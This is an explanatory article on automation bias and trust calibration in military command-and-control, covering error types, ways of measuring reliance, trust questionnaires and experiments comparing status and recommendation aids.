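# Automation Bias and Trust Calibration in Military Command-and-Control Experiments

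## What automation bias and calibrated trust mean

Automation bias is following a machine's output, or relying on its lack of alerts, without checking as much as the case warrants. Psychologists began to study it in the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits. It matters to armed forces because much of their command and control (C2), the people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces, now relies on decision support systems. This software informs or advises a human, who makes the decision. One example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US headquarters use to find and assign targets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits it with letting a 20-person team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. Twenty people cannot look at everything that 2,000 did, so it matters when they check the software's output and when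 they accept it unchecked.

Suppose an operator in an air-defence unit sees a new track heading in on a radar screen. The software compares the track's speed, height, route and transponder reply with stored profiles and labels it a hostile aircraft. The operator has seconds to accept the label and fire, or to reject it and wait. The console holds other evidence, perhaps a height reading that does not fit an attack or a timetable of civil flights, but reading it uses up that time. A mistaken identification, whatever its source, can kill people on civilian or friendly aircraft, as happened with the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988 and with Patriot missile batteries in 2003. Rejecting a correct label can get the unit hit. The software may also fail to label a track that it should.

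### Errors in both directions

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on five experiments, defined the two errors that make up automation bias. People commit an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. They commit a commission error when they follow a wrong directive or warning without verifying it or despite contradictory information. An operator who fires on a mislabelled airliner without reading its height makes a commission error, and one who lets an unlabelled missile through makes an omission error.

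Both definitions depend on evidence that the operator could have consulted. If an operator follows a wrong label and nothing on the console contradicts it, the cause is bad luck or a poor console, and it would be odd to call that bias. An operator who fires on every label without checking shows automation bias even if every label happens to be right, but this is harder for a researcher to detect because it doesn't appear in the error count.

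The general vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who sorted the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the job that remains for the human. The military soon adopted the terms misuse and disuse, which appear in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report.

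Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms and on designers who ignore how rare the thing to be detected is. Suppose that one track in a thousand is hostile, and that the software flags 99% of hostile tracks and, wrongly, 1% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and 99 of those get a flag, but so do 999 harmless ones. About ten in eleven flags are then false, although the software sounds 99% accurate. An operator who learns to ignore the flags is right that most are false, but will also ignore the correct ones.

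Algorithm aversion is a narrower term. It means rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement or another person's advice, so ignoring a poor aid does not count.

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that the operator rejects. To compute them, researchers must know which advice was wrong, so they usually insert errors on purpose (seeded errors). Neither rate explains why the operator followed the advice. Alberdi (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of the causes and lead organisations to adopt training and new procedures that address only some of them. An operator may never look at the contradicting instrument, may look and discount it, or may look without taking it in. A reminder to "check the gauges" would help with only some of these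 failures.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

People often use "trust" for all of the above, which causes confusion. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which supplies most of the definitions in current use, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The review links trust to reliance through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but not use it because engaging it takes too long. Workload or low confidence in their own skill can also lead operators to rely on a system they don't trust much. A questionnaire measures the attitude and a log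 of button presses records the behaviour, so the two may not agree.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust and leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities is distrust and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

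Trust that matches a system's average performance can still be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See added two further measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better from worse performance. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. Suppose identification software is right 90% of the time overall, with 99% accuracy over open sea and 50% beside a busy civil air route. An operator who trusts it "about 90%" everywhere is right on average but trusts it far too much beside the air route. For an engagement decision, calibrated trust is trust that matches how good the machine is in the case at hand.

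Lee and See wrote that an operator could base such trust on the machine's record (performance), the way it works (process) and the reason its designers built it (purpose). The goal of much military research on interfaces is to give operators more than the record. This is usually called transparency, meaning information on the display about the machine's goals, reasons and expected outcomes.

### Levels of automation

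The room for error also depends on what the machine may do by itself. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use.

| Level | What the computer does | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommend |
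| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Act on approval |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a set time | Act unless vetoed |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only when its own program calls for it | |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | |

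Decision support, with a human who keeps the decision, covers levels 2 to 5. The small step from level 5 to level 6 has a large effect at an air-defence console, because at level 6 the missile launches if a distracted operator fails to intervene, whereas at level 5 it launches only if the operator approves. Habit can reduce this difference, since an operator who approves every suggestion within a second is using a level 5 system much as if it were level 6.

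A known weakness of the scale is that it does not distinguish between two kinds of help. A status aid shows the situation, such as the probable identity of a track, while a recommendation aid suggests an action, such as holding fire. Later versions therefore split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. At a higher headquarters, the recommendation may be a whole course of action, which is a candidate plan that staff or software proposes to a commander.

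### The cockpit experiment

Much of the later literature starts from a non-military experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, they compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's NASA report describes the experiment in detail.

The participants were 80 undergraduates who took part for course credit. Each sat alone at a personal computer and flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They put most of their effort into using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target circle. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into a red zone, for a total of 100 events. Half the participants also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed messages about events and the action to take.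 The experimenters told this group that the aid might miss events or give faulty directives, but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

The experimenters made the aid fail on twelve of the events. It gave no prompt for six real events, and six times it displayed a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Of the same six unprompted events, participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while participants without it missed 0.18 (3%). Any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing. The report's discussion section puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but the reported mean implies 59%. The aided group followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). One participant followed none, and 23.1% followed all six.

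The omission result is strong because the comparison group faced identical events and differed only in having no aid. The commission result has no such baseline, since people without an aid could not follow its wrong advice. It is still striking because the correct reading was on the same screen.

Across all 100 events, the group with the aid gave more correct responses than the group without it, 88.67 against 83.68. The published abstract leads with the finding that people without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events where the aid failed. The aided group gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the twelve where it was not. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the mistakes are, and the total counts a missed gauge and a missed missile equally.

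The questionnaire afterwards shows how much trust and reliance can differ. The aid was 94% reliable both in prompting events and in its directives, but participants' average estimates were 81% and 82%. Those answers suggest they were somewhat too sceptical, yet they followed about two thirds of the wrong directives. Participants who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought the aid erred more often followed fewer (−0.44). Suspicion may have made them check, or checking may have shown them the errors, and it isn't possible to tell which from an analysis of 39 people.

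External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the setting where researchers found it, and it determines how much of this applies to a command post. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the gap as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from students who had two five-minute practice runs and nothing at stake. Trained crews might check more than the students did, or they might check less after seeing a good system be right for years.

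### Four kinds of study

Researchers have used four kinds of study to examine this question in the military. One is the laboratory task just described, in which participants repeat a simplified job many times and the researcher completely controls the advice they receive. It gives clean error rates and a proper comparison group, but the participants are often students, and the job never exactly matches the real one.

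In a simulator trial, trained operators perform tasks such as identifying tracks or supervising drones at a realistic console. The researcher can observe what they do under a realistic workload, including which instruments they consult and how long they take. Samples tend to be small because trained operators are hard to recruit, and participants know that no lives are at stake.

A survey experiment gives officers or cadets a written scenario and randomly varies one detail, such as whether the advice comes from a person or a machine. It can reach hundreds of respondents, including senior ones who would not take part in a simulator trial, but it records only what people say they would do. Skitka's report includes three early studies of a similar kind, which gave participants written scenarios about an airplane, a car and a nuclear power plant. These made the automated and non-automated information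 equally prominent so that nobody could overlook the contradiction between them. Any remaining preference for the machine would then have to come from discounting the other evidence.

A service experiment is an event that an armed service runs to try out new systems and ways of fighting; the US Army's Project Convergence is the best known. It uses real units, equipment and networks, and it can show whether the systems work together and how long decisions take. It usually lacks a comparison group. Many service experiments are also success-oriented exercises, which the organisers plan so that the systems are likely to work. If a system gives no wrong advice, the experiment cannot show whether operators would catch it.

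The question is pressing in 2026. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Maven helped select them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans always make the final decision, but the former State Department official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that they have very little time to review each target. During the same war, a false AI-assisted report nearly led US forces to intercept a Chinese ship (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

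## How experiments measure reliance on advice

Even if humans always make the final decision, as Admiral Cooper said, they may accept wrong advice often or rarely. To measure how often, researchers sort cases into four outcomes, based on whether the advice was right and whether the operator followed it.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
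| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

The over-reliance rate is a conditional probability. Its denominator is the total of the table's bottom row, which holds the cases with wrong advice, while the under-reliance rate uses the total of the top row, which holds the cases with correct advice. An operator who accepts all advice has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of 0%, so either rate alone can mislead.

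### The choice of denominator

Some measures divide by all trials instead, which makes errors look rare when the aid is usually right. The students in the cockpit experiment followed 65% of the wrong directives, but these made up fewer than 4% of the 100 events. Such figures depend heavily on how many aid errors the experimenters inserted.

The share of wrong-advice trials in which operators agree with the aid can overstate reliance, because some operators would have given the same wrong answer unaided. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice, and count only the trials where the advice contradicted it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching away from a right answer after receiving wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two success rates. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first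 answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches.

Researchers have not settled on one method. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, nearly all with lay participants. Ten judged reliance by the final decision alone, ten also considered the first answer, as just described, and two used a different scheme. Over-reliance rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

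### A worked example

Suppose an operator must label each of 1,000 tracks as hostile or harmless. The operator alone is right 70% of the time and the aid 85%, and their errors are independent, so neither is more likely to be wrong on a track the other mislabels. Both are right in 595 cases and both are wrong in 45. They disagree in the other 360. Since there are only two possible labels, exactly one of them is right in each of these cases, the aid in 255 and the operator in 105.

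An operator who ignores the aid gets 700 right, and one who always follows it gets 850. An operator who follows it in 80% of the disagreements, chosen at random, gets 595 + 204 + 21 = 820. An operator who follows 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice in those disagreements gets about 877. The table shows each operator's over-reliance figure under the three denominators, assuming that operators keep their answer whenever the aid agrees with it.

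| What the operator does in disagreements | Correct out of 1,000 | Wrong advice followed, as a share of all cases | As a share of wrong advice | As a share of wrong advice that contradicted the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the aid | 700 | 4.5% | 30% | 0% |
| Always follows the aid | 850 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows it 80% of the time, at random | 820 | 12.9% | 86% | 80% |
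| Follows 90% of right and 50% of wrong advice | 877 | 9.8% | 65% | 50% |

An operator who never looks at the aid still "follows" 30% of its wrong advice by making the same mistakes. The last two operators override the aid in 20% and 22% of disagreements, yet one gets 57 more cases right because only that operator can tell good advice from bad. Researchers could not detect this difference from a log of overrides. Without that ability, overriding lowers accuracy here, because the aid is right in 71% of disagreements. The selective operator gets more cases right than the aid only because that operator rejects about 52 wrong recommendations and about 25 right ones.

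The usual way of diagnosing errors, by comparing how many of each type an operator makes, can mislead. The operator who follows at random makes 135 mistakes in disagreements, 84 by accepting wrong advice and 51 by rejecting right advice. Although most of these mistakes come from over-reliance, the operator would do better by following the aid every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same contradiction in published studies, where teams did worse than the AI alone although most of their losses came from accepting its errors.

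Their remedy is to define reliance as the probability of following the aid when it disagrees with the human, and to compare the human's decisions with those of an ideally rational person who has the same information. They then separate the loss in score caused by following the aid too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the console holds enough evidence to settle every disagreement, so that a perfect operator would get 955 right. The selective operator gets 78 fewer right. Someone who followed the aid just as often, but chose the cases as well as possible, would get 928. The selective operator therefore loses 27 cases by following the aid too often and 51 by choosing the wrong cases, and telling the operator to trust the aid less would address only the 27. If the console held no evidence beyond the two answers, the rational policy would be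 to follow the aid every time.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, offers another way to separate these abilities. Sensitivity (written d′) measures how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case, and response bias (c) measures how far they lean towards one response whatever the case. When the task is to judge advice, a "hit" means accepting right advice and a "false alarm" means accepting wrong advice. The formulas are

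d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. In the disagreements above, the operator who follows at random accepts 80% of both right and wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 0. The selective operator has a d′ of 1.28. Both have a negative c (−0.84 and −0.64), which means that both lean towards accepting.

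In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used these measures in a task they designed with Australia's defence research agency. In their first experiment, 73 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission, with advice from a recommender that was wrong in 20% of cases. When the display showed how the recommender had calculated its scores, the students accepted 92% of its correct advice, against 88% with a simpler display. Their bias towards agreeing also grew, from −0.30 to −0.48, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Reporting only the 92% would have made the fuller display look like a success. However, the researchers' pooled analysis of earlier experiments with this task found that such displays made people's use of the advice more accurate.

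The same formulas can describe the aid. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study with Canada's defence research agency, asked 70 adults to find naval mines in sonar images. The aid was right on 83% of images throughout, with a d′ of 2, but the researchers changed its bias. At one setting it raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 11 of 50 mines. At the other it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 5 of 50. Participants who did not know about the change became more willing to report a mine when the aid flagged mines more often. Participants told about the false-alarm rate showed no significant shift.

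At the setting with fewer false alarms, 13% of the aid's alarms were false, and a mine was present in 20% of its silences (the cases where it gave no alarm). At the other setting, 21% of alarms and 12% of silences were wrong. An operator who knows only that the aid is "83% reliable" cannot tell whether to double-check its alarms or its silences. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* therefore distinguishes compliance, the share of the aid's alarms that screeners accept, from reliance in a narrow sense, the share of its silences that they accept. Accepting a false silence is an omission error, so a study that scores only responses to alarms will miss it.

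### Recording what operators check

An operator can get an accurate result by luck, without examining the evidence. To record what participants checked, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system whose readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them. Each click opened a reading for ten seconds, and two to four readings were enough to verify the aid's diagnosis of most faults. The click log shows whether the participant had opened the necessary readings before accepting the diagnosis, so researchers can detect uncritical acceptance even when the aid is right.

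In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, but few of those who had checked everything followed it. These percentages count people, so they are not directly comparable with rates that count pieces of advice. A click also does not prove that the person took in the reading. Manzey and his co-authors concluded that some participants look at contradictory information without processing it.

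Time spent checking is easy to record but can be hard to interpret. In one study, people whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it spent longer checking than people whose aid only made recommendations. This doesn't necessarily mean that more automation made them more careful, because the veto version gave them a fixed interval in which to decide, so the two groups worked under different time pressure.

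### Trust questionnaires

To measure trust, which is an attitude, rather than reliance, which is a behaviour, researchers most often use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements, such as "The system is reliable", usually on a seven-point scale. Seven of the statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury found that trust and distrust ratings moved in opposite directions, and they concluded that trust and distrust were two ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

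In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch and rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fit separate scales for trust and distrust, but not a single scale. A single average can therefore hide the fact that a person both values a system and is wary of it, which may be a sensible attitude for an air-defence operator. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a military study of undersea threat detection, trust fell as participants grew tired or used the aid for longer, while distrust stayed the same.

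Questionnaire length is another obstacle, since an operator cannot answer twelve questions in the middle of a task. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) introduces a three-item version whose scores change with a system's trustworthiness and predict people's intention to rely on its advice, which may differ from their actual reliance.

People's stated trust in automation poorly predicts how much they depend on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". In the mine-detection study, trust scores did not differ between the two false-alarm settings, even though the uninformed participants had changed how readily they reported mines.

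Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a similar split between trust and reliance. They analysed data from 80 online participants who judged, with an automated aid, whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Average trust stayed flat in both groups, but the rate at which participants switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second.

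A drop in the switching rate after an aid becomes less accurate does not prove that people noticed the change, because the rate combines responses to right and wrong advice. The selective operator in the worked example switches in 78% of disagreements when the aid is 85% accurate. If the aid's accuracy fell to 60%, an operator with the same habits would switch in only 66% of disagreements, because more of the advice would be wrong. To show that people had become more cautious, a researcher would have to report switching rates for right and wrong advice separately.

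### Answering before seeing the advice

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. This design shows when the advice changed someone's mind and also works for numerical answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure called weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the aid's. An analyst who estimates 40 vehicles, sees the aid's figure of 60 and settles on 55 has moved three quarters of the way.

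Requiring participants to judge each case before they see the advice fits some military work badly, because at an air-defence console the label may appear together with the track. It also makes participants look at the evidence in every case, so the absence of an alert cannot lead them to skip it. In the cockpit experiment, much of the gap in missed events between students with and without an aid would probably have disappeared if everyone had had to report each gauge before the aid responded.

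The design also excludes anchoring, in which advice seen first shapes how a person reads the evidence that follows. For example, an operator who first sees "hostile" may look for signs of an attack. However, an operator who has already answered "harmless" may defend that answer. Holland and colleagues suggested that answering first may itself change how people see the advice.

Researchers who show the advice from the start can still compare the results with those of a group that has no aid. In the worked example, unaided operators make the same mistake as the aid in 30% of the cases where it is wrong, so an over-reliance rate of 65% would imply that the aid caused roughly the other 35 points. Researchers can use this comparison to estimate the aid's average effect on a group, but not to identify which operators it misled.

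### Measuring soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons

The US Defense Department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop standard methods for this kind of measurement. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal took on the work for AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how the laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six events.

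| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with the robots expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems and heard explanations of their failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in simulation |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Operated new systems over three weeks with simulated munitions |
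| Engineering event | 23 | Used the four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18) or trained with the armed robot (6) |

The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because the existing ones drew mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations. With help from West Point staff, it built the questions around a choice between the AI and a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier they depend on in combat. The questions cover staying concealed, avoiding fire on friendly troops, providing covering fire, protecting a flank and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Soldiers answer using five-point scales, true-or-false choices and short written replies.

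The first version of the questionnaire did not work well. The laboratory ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, on data from 67 soldiers across three events. Three groups made sense: whether the device works and follows the plan, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. A fourth group contained positive statements about trust that ran in the opposite direction to the rest. The team concluded that the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, and attributed this to some confusing questions that asked two things at once. The sample was also small for a factor analysis, compared with 1,485 people in the test of the older scale.

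The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration, because the researchers assigned soldiers to groups whose drones differed in how well they performed. The event ended when all three drones had broken, and because the armed robot malfunctioned, only four of its six operators completed a round of practice. In the virtual environment, the laboratory recorded both how much soldiers relied on the equipment and what they said about it. Mezzacappa and colleagues give no rates of over-reliance or under-reliance for any of the events, and the analysis was still under way when they published.

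## Recommendations, raw information and first failures

Earlier laboratory and simulator experiments do report what people did when the advice was wrong. Several compared different forms of advice, and their results suggest that a wrong instruction does more damage than a wrong description of the situation.

### Four stages of help

The four-stage division of an operator's work comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). At an air-defence console, the stages look like this:

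| Stage | What the software might do | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Steer the radar, join its returns into tracks, filter out clutter | Work out what each track is, decide, act |
| Analysing it | Label a track hostile | Decide, act |
| Choosing an action | Recommend firing or holding fire | Approve or reject, act |
| Acting | Launch the missile | Intervene if there is time |

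A status aid works mainly at the second stage and a recommendation aid at the third. Both differ from raw information, such as the height and speed that the radar measured before any software interpreted them. An operator who sees only the label "hostile" has no more chance of spotting a misidentification than one who sees only "fire".

Software can also do more or less within a stage. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), the psychologist Christopher Wickens gives the example of a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. It could display all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one, and offer a choice ("climb or turn left") or a single command ("climb"). Wickens combines the stage and this level into one measure, the degree of automation. As it rises, he expects the aid to help more when it is right and hurt more when it is wrong, which he compares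 to taller trees falling harder.

A wrong recommendation probably does more harm than a wrong status report, because an operator who is told only that a track is hostile must still choose what to do, and may notice while choosing that the label doesn't fit. The difference should shrink when the choice follows directly from the label, for example under orders to fire on anything hostile.

A recommendation also contains a judgement about costs. Suppose the software puts the probability that a track is hostile at p. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the harm done by a hostile aircraft that gets through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the harm of shooting down a harmless one. Firing is then the better choice only if

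p > F / (F + M)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the harmless aircraft might be an airliner, and the commander considers shooting it down nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the threshold is 90%. At p = 70%, software that uses the 50% threshold recommends firing, but a commander who uses the 90% threshold should refuse, even if the commander accepts the 70% estimate. A status aid displays the estimate and lets the commander weigh the harms, while a recommendation aid uses the weights its designers chose.

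A recommendation can be wrong even when the diagnosis behind it is right. An air traffic control aid may correctly detect that two aircraft are on course to collide and then advise one to climb into the path of a third.

### Experiments on status and recommendation

In *Status or Recommendation*, an early study, Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared three forms of decision aid in a simulated aircraft-identification task. Some participants received the aid's identification of each aircraft, some a recommended response, and some both, while a comparison group had no aid. When the aid was accurate, all three forms improved performance by about the same amount. When it was inaccurate, performance fell least among participants who received only the identification.

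The next step was to test trained operators in a realistic simulator. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) asked 27 pilots to fly 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can both cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do with the controls. The researchers also varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

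Accurate information from either display helped the pilots, but inaccurate information left them worse off than pilots with no aid. The loss was especially large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Pilots presumably most want advice in unfamiliar conditions, where they also have the least knowledge to check it against. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. The groups were small, with nine pilots each, but the comparison with unaided pilots shows that the wrong advice did harm.

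Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied the same question in command and control in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Their 18 participants did a "sensor-to-shooter" task, named after the chain from detecting a target to firing on it. On a simulated battlefield map, they had to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and the friendly unit that should engage it. One form of automation supplied relevant information. Three others supported the decision itself, narrowing the options to different degrees. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

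Participants decided faster than they did unaided when the aid was right, but their accuracy fell when it was wrong. In the 80% condition, accuracy fell further with all three forms of decision support than with the information aid. In the 60% condition, it fell equally whatever the form of the aid. A plausible explanation is that people who see an aid fail in two of every five cases check its advice whatever its form, so the form matters only once the aid is reliable enough for them to stop checking. According to Wickens, a conflict-detection aid begins to outperform unaided work at about 75% reliability, so the 60% aid would be a poor one to rely on in any case.

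The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, for example when an urgent target appears. The operator must pick a missile that can reach the new target in time with enough fuel and a suitable warhead, and must consider which planned target will then go unstruck. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies human-machine interaction, described tests of a display for this job in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). When the software ranked the candidate missiles, people chose faster but made more errors if other information on the display contradicted the ranking. The designers dropped the ranking from the later prototype, which still gathered and filtered the information on each missile but left the comparison to the operator.

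Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved but performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely when a design crossed from analysing information to selecting an action, which is the line between status aids and recommendation aids. People with more automation also knew less about their situation, which could explain why they coped badly with failures. Wickens describes this last effect as weak but statistically significant, and warns that the correlation does not establish a cause.

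### How a good record reduces checking

The difference that Rovira and her co-authors found between an 80% reliable aid and a 60% reliable one suggests that people adjust their checking to the aid's record. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained that an operator with several jobs has limited attention and tends to move it away from whatever the automation seems to be handling well. The operator may then skip the raw readings or, like some participants in the life-support simulation, look at them without processing them. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both complacency (poor monitoring of automation) and automation bias arise this way, in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure them.

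Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had already found evidence that competing tasks make people miss automation failures. Their participants monitored an automated engine system while steering with a joystick and managing fuel. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants detected about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they detected about four fifths. People who only monitored the automation caught nearly all the failures, so monitoring was not too hard in itself.

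A model that Wickens uses to predict where operators look makes this idea more exact. The chance that an operator looks at a display rises with how much it stands out (salience), how often something happens there (expectancy) and how much it matters (value), and falls with the effort of moving the eyes to it. If a label has been right a hundred times, the operator expects the height reading to add nothing, so expectancy drops even though the reading matters as much as before.

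Less checking then makes the software's record look better than it is. Suppose software mislabels 2% of tracks, and an operator checks one label in ten across 500 tracks. About ten labels are wrong, and the operator finds about one of them. An operator who counts this as one mistake in 500 believes the error rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Dividing by the 50 labels checked gives the correct 2%. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, this loop continues until a failure has consequences that the operator can't miss.

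Some reduction in checking is reasonable, however. Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that researchers should not call an operator complacent unless the operator checks less often than an ideal observer would. If an operator has checked 300 labels and found no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1% (dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate 95% upper limit). At that rate, the delay from checking every label for ten seconds may do more harm than the errors it would catch. This calculation assumes that the next case resembles the previous 300. That assumption fails if an enemy changes tactics or a unit moves its battery beside a civil air route, and the software's past record would not show the change.

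### The first failure

The first error after a long run of correct advice is therefore the hardest to catch. Wickens describes an experiment on this with a simulated space-station robot arm. The 36 trained participants steered the arm by hand, steered it with an on-screen line marking the best path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly for six trials. On the seventh, wrong coordinates sent the line into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

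Participants performed best with the autopilot while it worked and worst with it when it failed. The line alone improved performance over manual control and did little harm on the seventh trial. This supports status displays, but the study compared the line with a machine that acted by itself, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a recommendation that a person can refuse. A computer model of attention predicted the three groups' responses to the failure with a correlation of 0.97, but with only three conditions, a high correlation can easily arise by chance.

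An automated aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. Earlier studies of decision aids had compared these two failures without making them equally unexpected. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) separated them in an experiment where participants diagnosed faults in a simulated system that controls the air and other conditions in a sealed environment. An aid gave perfect diagnoses over several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one aided group a wrong diagnosis and another no diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

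When the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. A wrong diagnosis and a missing one both worsened all three measures, but the wrong one cut accuracy far more. People whose aid gave no advice took longer and were only somewhat less accurate. Wickens and colleagues note that research on alarms had found the reverse order, with false alarms disturbing people's use of automation more than missed events did. For decision aids, they recommend that the software indicate when its confidence is low.

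Missing advice can be harmful. People who know that something is wrong and get no diagnosis can see that they must find the cause themselves, but a radar track with no label may look exactly as a harmless track normally does. Silence was just as uninformative in the cockpit experiment, where students missed many of the events that the aid failed to prompt.
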